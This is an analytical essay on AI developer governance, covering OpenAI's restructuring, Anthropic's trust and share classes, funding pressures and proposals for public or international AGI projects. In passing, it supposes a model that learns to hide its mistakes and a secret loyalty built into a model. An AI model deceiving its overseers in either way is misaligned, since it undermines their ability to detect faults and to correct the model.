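In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic already had. The nonprofit would have kept shares and concentrated on charitable work. Investors had a lot of influence by then. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

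The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the plan because it involved a charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the final deal that October, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The deal also removed the caps on investors' returns, because investors wanted ordinary shares and OpenAI needed their money.

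Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Normally, though, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the deal protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. She also pointed out that many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the developer of RLHF, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings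 as a non-voting observer.

The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. Its stake is worth $130 billion, so if halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion, 26 times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. Hansmann's argument still applies, because no director can keep the $6.5 billion. But directors who want to use that money to cure diseases have a respectable reason to allow the release.

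### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and others had turned a charity he helped fund into a business for their own gain. He got further than most donors would, because the judge let him argue at trial that his gifts had created a charitable trust. In May 2026 a California jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

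The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors' trust, but it does suggest that donors are poorly placed to hold a charity to its purpose. OpenAI changed publicly and in stages, explaining each one, so a donor could easily wait until it was too late to sue. Most donors also couldn't afford such a case. Musk could, but he owned a competing AI developer, and emails from 2017 showed that he had supported creating a for-profit and wanted control of it.

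### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders organised it as a public benefit corporation, not a charity, with the stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". They then added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share and uses it to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that AI could do unusually large harm or good to people outside the company, and that laws haven't yet adapted to this. It also argues that public benefit and commercial success don't conflict in most daily decisions, but the trust exists for those where they do.

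Anthropic now has five classes of shares, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
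| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. The founders vote their single share as a block if most of them agree. If they don't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have been members of their company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Until then, the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still control the vote.

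On paper, the trust can dismiss Anthropic's leaders, because it can replace four of the seven directors. But when the trust fills one of those four seats, the "designated" seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee.

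So the trust can count on choosing three directors and the founders on choosing three, and Anthropic's employees may decide which side has a majority. They own shares in the company and work for its leaders. In 2023 the employees of OpenAI faced a similar choice and overwhelmingly backed the chief executive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presumably has this in mind when he concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. But the employees' influence is limited, because a designated director can vote as she likes once she is in place.

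A vacancy can also affect who controls the board. In October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). As chief executive, Dario Amodei could have won any vote that split the two groups. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

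### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five places and had four trustees when Anthropic filed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them may have a financial interest in Anthropic. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board committee on which Daniela Amodei sits.

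This keeps investors from picking their own overseers, but it also means that weak trustees could keep choosing weak successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have protected the mission or made the trust less independent. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. A trustee who has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell will probably rely on what Anthropic's own staff tell her.

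The trustees might not even face that decision. Frazier found no explicit rule in the filing requiring that the decision to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its only two members were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, neither of them an AI researcher.

### Who can amend Anthropic's rules

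Critics once thought investors might be able to abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that a large majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, but Anthropic hadn't disclosed how large. If Amazon and Google held enough votes, the trust might lose its power as soon as it cost them money. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found the thresholds in a version of the company's charter. One way to change the arrangement required 85% of the voting shares, excluding the trust's.

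That danger has shrunk. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no votes. The charter in force in early October had no clause that let shareholders override the trust, and the trust's special share couldn't be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. After the share sale, outside investors can't win any general vote unless the founders support them or are divided. The founders' share therefore protects the trust from investors, but it also means that nearly any deal to change the rules needs the founders' agreement.

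The trust agreement is harder to assess. Loops suspects that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported on 22 October that the trust could block important decisions but that its terms were still undisclosed. Stokel-Walker, writing after the filing, says changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. That should reassure people who like the current arrangement, but it would also make poor oversight by the trustees hard to fix.

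Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer can't replace them all at once. The trust would become the main power over the company, which may be the best reason to care who the trustees are. But AGI could arrive long before the founders leave.

### Who can sue Anthropic

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal freedom than ordinary directors. If they delay a model for safety reasons, an investor who loses money will find it hard to win a lawsuit, because the law requires directors to weigh the public's interests too. But while the law allows them to put safety first, it doesn't require them to.

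In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A safety donor could afford that many and would then have the right to sue, but she would probably lose. Courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, and if a sensible person could have made the same decision. People who own no shares can't bring such a claim, although the company's stated purpose is to benefit them.

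### Who pays for Anthropic's next model

Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sale. More than a year earlier, it was a private company that depended on a few large investors for each funding round. It is now much freer to refuse investors' money.

That freedom may not last long. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the 12 months after 30 September, out of roughly $900 billion in commitments over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At that rate, the new money alone would last about 20 months. Revenue will cover part of the bill, but only if Anthropic keeps selling competitive models, and the company would still owe its chip suppliers if the board stopped developing models for a year.

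The suppliers are also investors. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. They got no votes, but Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in 2023 didn't come from votes either. Some of the suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries unlock further payments, and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights their shares don't, but that there is no evidence they have used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

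### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Eight days later, Lichtenberg reported from the filing that Anthropic had put 846.8 million non-voting shares into the fund. At the offering price they were worth about $70 billion, or 38 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. However, Anthropic does not intend the fund to pay for its safety research.

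The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not a charity, so the non-distribution constraint doesn't apply to it. Anthropic chose this form so the fund could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

Less is settled about who decides where the money goes. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named neither an overseer nor any recipients. The company's board decides whether to add shares. Since Anthropic owns the fund, the board would normally also have the final say on spending, unless it signs that power away. An independent charity's directors could refuse a request from the company that endowed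 them, but a subsidiary's managers usually can't.

The fund also grows with Anthropic, so it has the same problem as donors who hold AI shares. A pause that lowered the share price would leave less money for displaced workers. Anthropic presents the link to its growth as a benefit to the public, which will be partly true if AI puts many people out of work while making the company richer.

### Whether these structures have changed any decision

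Defenders of Anthropic can point to things it did to its own disadvantage. Dario Amodei listed some of these in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the company, and Mowshowitz goes through the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The list includes support for a Californian AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, a dispute with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the delay of a model called Mythos.

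Mythos is probably the best example, because Anthropic had a finished product that customers wanted. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, because Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that attackers could have used it widely. An ordinary company with impatient shareholders might have sold it at once.

But Amodei credits these choices to a strategy of leading by example from the frontier, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the trust made him choose them. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices involved sacrifice, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons. A charter shows its strength when it stops leaders from doing something they want to do, and there is no public case of the trust stopping Anthropic's founders. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees argued against Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause unilaterally or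 agreed with it.

Anthropic's structure has probably had the more modest effect of letting Amodei choose the delay, since investors who disliked it couldn't vote him out. That helps only while the founders want to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, but its charter has no public purpose and it has one of the weaker safety records among the leading developers.

OpenAI offers better evidence that a charter can constrain a company, because its leaders didn't get what they wanted. They published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and investors were waiting for it, but they changed it after talks with two attorneys general. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, those officials would have had no charitable assets to protect. The control that the nonprofit kept may be weak, since most of the people who hold it also help run the business,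 and there seems to be no public case of the safety committee halting a release. OpenAI did pause training in August 2026, but that was just after the Hugging Face breach, which may have been reason enough on its own.

An overseer with clear legal powers can still lose to an owner when its decisions cost the owner money. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Boycotts followed, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the next months, according to Fortune (2026), though it had other troubles at the time. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territory. Unilever later removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and then spun off its ice cream brands.

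Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position than that board because it can replace the company's own directors and no parent company can sell Anthropic. But no outside official has to approve a major change at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI needed such approval in 2025. Because Anthropic was never a charity, no attorney general has the same duty to protect its purpose.

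## Whether a public project can be kept free of developers' incentives

A project with no shareholders still needs researchers, chips, contractors and political support, and any of these can bring in commercial incentives. OpenAI had no investors at first, but took them on to pay for computing. A government could pay for computing itself, but it would still have to hire people who had worked for a developer or would later work for one, and it would probably still have rivals.

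### Staff who may want a developer's job next

Most people who know how to train the largest models work for developers, so a public project would have to recruit from them, and some recruits would expect to go back. A researcher might think she has a 50% chance of getting a job at a developer that pays $1 million a year more than the project does. If a reputation for delaying models cuts that chance to 30%, her caution costs her an expected $200,000 for each year she would have spent there, even if nobody puts pressure on her.

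The project could make leavers wait two years before joining a developer, and pay them in the meantime. If it had 1,000 researchers, lost a tenth of them each year and paid each leaver $500,000 a year to wait, this would cost $100 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day. Recruitment would be a bigger problem than the expense, because many good researchers would turn down a job that kept them out of a fast-moving field for two years after they left, especially if they thought AGI would arrive in that time.

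Public safety institutes already have this problem, with much weaker barriers. In 2025 the British institute advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, more than half of the pay was a special allowance for technical skills. Anthropic was advertising American research jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares.

People move in both directions between the institutes and developers. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led safety work at the American institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. The institutes want people who have worked at developers, because a tester who has never trained a large model will miss things. Not everyone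 who leaves an institute joins a developer. Geoffrey Irving, for example, went to Resolution. Nobody seems to have published how many staff go from the institutes to developers, or whether those people had tested developers' models more leniently.

For up to two years after they leave, senior British civil servants may need permission to take outside jobs. The usual conditions limit lobbying and the use of confidential information, but seldom forbid the job. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the British institute's first chair, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large general-purpose models. Selling shares removes one incentive to favour developers, but a public body can't stop someone from hoping to work for one later.

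Some governments now bring in technologists for short terms. In December 2025 the American government announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists who would serve for two years, and partner companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed to consider hiring them afterwards. In Britain, Meta provided $1 million for a fellowship that places AI engineers in government for a year. Neither scheme is part of a safety institute. An AGI project that recruited this way would get skilled people quickly, but they would have a reason to please the companies that might hire them next.

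### Chips, contractors and stolen models

Renting computing power makes a project depend on companies that sell AI. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity they deliver. A public project with a similar contract would have to pay for idle chips during any pause, and its managers would have to explain the waste to a finance ministry. They could cover the cost by selling access to the project's models, but that would give them an incentive to build better models to sell.

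More flexible contracts are available at a higher price. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter went to short-term commitments. Anthropic says this computing "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

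A flexible rental contract also makes it easier for the supplier to leave. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. A public project that rented on the same terms could lose its computers to a rival in the middle of its safety tests.

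Owning the data centres would be safer, but a one-gigawatt site costs roughly $50 billion to build and equip, takes years, and still needs chips from Nvidia or another supplier. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A public project would also have to guess its needs in advance, and a government that has spent $50 billion on a site will want it used.

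The developers that Forethought wants its project to hire would be the most direct source of a profit motive. If a contractor were paid 5% of the cost of each training run, it would earn $5 billion from a $100 billion run and $15 billion from a $300 billion run, so it would gain $10 billion by saying that the larger model was safe to train.

A fixed fee would remove the reward for making the training run larger or finishing it sooner. But a developer that could earn far more on its own might refuse the work unless the government had banned it from competing. Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the models, though a two-thirds majority of members could let a company sell them. A contractor that hoped to get that permission would still have a commercial interest in the models.

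The theft of its model could make a careful project rush its safety tests. If the project is a year ahead and plans to spend eight months on tests, a rival that steals the model on the first day of testing can release it the same week. The project then has to choose between finishing the tests and keeping up with the rival. Good security makes theft less likely, but it requires vetted staff, isolated computers and few visitors. This slows research and keeps out independent scientists who might notice that a test was too easy.

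Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that one large project could spend more on security than several smaller ones, but would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew big enough, it could also have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

### Rivals, and governments that want to win

A rival can make a project hurry even if nobody working there cares about money. Imagine a public project that puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it tests its AGI fully and releases it first, 20% if it skips some tests and releases it first, and 40% if a rival gets there first. Full testing would give the rival an even chance of winning, so the overall risk would be half of 10% plus half of 40%, or 25%. Skipping tests would guarantee first place, with a risk of 20%. The project should therefore skip them, although it has no investors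 and wants only to avoid a disaster. Full testing is the better choice only if

chance of losing < (risk if rushed − risk if tested) ÷ (risk if rival wins − risk if tested)

With these numbers, the chance of losing would have to be below one in three.

Whether a public project rushes depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its rival is. If the rival's AGI would really carry a risk of only 20%, full testing would reduce the overall risk to 15%, and rushing would be a mistake. People tend to trust their own care more than a competitor's, so two projects that each think the other is reckless may both rush. An agreement between them would remove the pressure to rush, but each would have to let the other inspect its data centres. Banning one project would also remove the pressure, but it would leave the other with a monopoly.

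Ministers may also want their project to win because of an election or because they fear another country. Forethought points out that a government that merges its AGI companies to beat China will find it harder to slow down at the crucial time, even if the merger has given it a longer lead.

Politicians can also have commercial prospects. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the British safety institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and the official who reviewed the jobs told him not to lobby the government for the companies.

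Governments could shield an AGI project from this pressure by fixing its budget for many years and barring ministers from dismissing its leaders for being slow. But voters would also struggle to remove reckless leaders.

### Four earlier projects

CERN has probably come closest to keeping commercial motives out. Twelve European governments founded the physics laboratory in 1954 under a treaty that rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. In 1994 its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider, which cost over 4 billion Swiss francs. Companies supplied the magnets, but none owned the collider's discoveries. In September 2008, nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection wrecked part of it. CERN spent a year on repairs and then ran the machine at about half its designed energy until 2013, although Fermilab, an American laboratory, was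 looking for the same particle, the Higgs boson. CERN still found it first, in 2012. So a public laboratory with a rival can accept a long delay for safety. But CERN risked only its prestige, while a government that came second to AGI might lose much more. An AGI project that published its results as CERN does would also give its rivals the model.

The Manhattan Project kept most of the profit motive out of one very large contract. The US Army took charge in 1942, and by the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion. That is roughly $30 billion in today's money, or what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in nine months. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of $1, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering from the First World War. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany, the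 project's original rival, was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The army tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project also failed to keep its design secret. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The comparison is weakest for the contractors, because DuPont had no bomb business of its own, whereas today's developers would hope to sell much of what they built for a government.

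Competition from a company sped up the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project began in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion, mostly from American taxpayers. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years for about $300 million and sell access to its data. By October the public project had moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, which it later brought forward to 2000. Its scientists had no shares at stake, but they feared that Celera would control the results and that Congress would stop paying. The public project kept its rule of publishing new data within a day, which helped Celera but also stopped anyone from owning that data. The economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's restrictions on genes it had sequenced first reduced later research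 and product development on them by 20% to 30%. The public project's rough draft harmed nobody, and scientists had filled most of its gaps by 2003. But a rushed AGI might leave no time for corrections, and publishing it would give everyone access to a dangerous model.

Intelsat, on which Forethought models its project, had a private company, Comsat, inside it from the start. Congress set up Comsat in 1962 and split its shares between communications companies and the public, in a sale that raised $200 million. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the telephone company AT&T had been working on medium-altitude satellites, which were closer to ready but would have served mainly rich countries. Intelsat instead used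 higher satellites, which reached every continent by 1969, so governments did override the strongest commercial interest. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share of the votes, originally 60.1%, at 40%. Intelsat lost customers to competing satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001, after the end of the Cold War had removed much of America's reason for supporting it. Its near-monopoly had lasted more than a decade, which might be long enough to develop AGI. But the American government controlled the rockets that Intelsat needed, while companies own nearly all of today's AI chips. An AI model, unlike a satellite network, can also be stolen by copying a file.

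### A monopoly, and limits on whoever leads it

Forethought thinks most of the benefit of an international project depends on the project having a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and on something stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

A monopoly would let the project pause for a few months without losing first place. Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10^27 calculations. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model couldn't do much of the work of AI research. The project could change the 10^27 limit as algorithms improved.

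Merging all Western AGI projects would end the competition among them, but they would still compete with China. Forethought found that pooling the projects' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. The merged project might also be slower than the companies it replaced. And it would lose some benefits of competition, since rival developers look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

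If the monopoly covered the whole world, the main danger would be the project itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. Other companies would no longer have experts with the skill and motive to find a secret loyalty that someone had built into the model. The draft treaty says the AI shouldn't be loyal to any one country or person, but outsiders would need deep access to check.

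The project could share some of its power by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But it could reverse this policy once it was strong enough. The policy would also give those companies a reason to lobby for more capable models, which is the incentive the project was supposed to remove.

The two conditions also conflict. A worldwide ban on rivals would work only with the support of the United States, the country the second condition is meant to restrain. Forethought's author suspects the United States wouldn't accept switches that let other founders shut down the data centres. A footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips, it would still have that half after every other founder had destroyed its share.

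The author has also become more hesitant about the idea since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. If they do, keeping commerce out would be a drawback of the project rather than a benefit.

### Bostrom's case for working with the companies

Bostrom would rather use the companies' incentives than try to keep them out, especially if AGI is close. No international organisation runs a leading AGI project, and as far as anyone knows, no national government does. He doubts that governments would now agree to a "CERN for AI" big enough to get far ahead of its competitors. Ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved from human level to far beyond it within months. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the leading company and senior officials, or government representatives working inside the company.

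Intelsat's history somewhat supports his point about time. The first agreements came two years after the 1962 law, even though the United States had a large technical lead, wanted a quick result and negotiated with only a few allies. The permanent agreements took another four years, from 1969 to 1973. A government that expected AGI in ten years would have time to negotiate like this. If AGI were two years away, the members might be signing their first agreement as it arrived, before they had built any data centres.

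But Bostrom's plan is quick because it leaves most of the incentives unchanged. He notes that defence contractors have protected themselves from government takeover by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts, and that AGI companies might do the same. Those tactics would also make a government less willing to block a dangerous model. The plan is probably more practical than a treaty if time is short, but a government's veto is useful only if its officials will risk angering a company that might later hire them.

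### What donors could build

A charitable project would avoid some of the political pressure but couldn't pay for AGI. Nolan reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, 484 times what donors expect to give to AI safety this year. The payments run until 2045, so an annual comparison is fairer. A later filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That is about $106 billion a year, or 57 times this year's expected donations.

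The table gives rough costs for training a model once. It assumes that a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 calculations. Newer chips may be cheaper for the same work. The last row is Forethought's forecast.

| Model | Calculations in training | Cost of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| The largest that MAGIC, the proposed treaty project, would first have let outsiders train | 10^24 | $1.4 million |
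| GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million |
| The largest that Forethought's treaty would allow without approval | 10^27 | $1.4 billion |
| The largest that Forethought expects by the end of the decade | No figure | $1 trillion |

Developers usually spend more computing on experiments than on the final run, so a whole project would cost several times these amounts.

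Donors could therefore afford a model on the scale of GPT-4. They could train it twice for $56 million, once with a step that might teach it to hide its mistakes and once without. For many purposes, they could start from a model that anyone can download instead of training one from scratch. They could also build systems that monitor companies' agents, as LawZero hopes to, and pay people to test developers' models.

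A single run at Forethought's limit would use three-quarters of this year's $1.85 billion in donations. The full amount would rent SpaceX's chips for about six weeks on Anthropic's terms. At this rate, donations would take 27 years to cover a one-gigawatt data centre, which would be obsolete long before then.

A project that stayed small could do without investors, customers and long contracts for chips. It could hire people who would rather not work for a developer, and it would have little to gain from calling a model safe. But if its leaders decided they had to build AGI themselves, they would need a government or investors to pay for it, as OpenAI's founders did.
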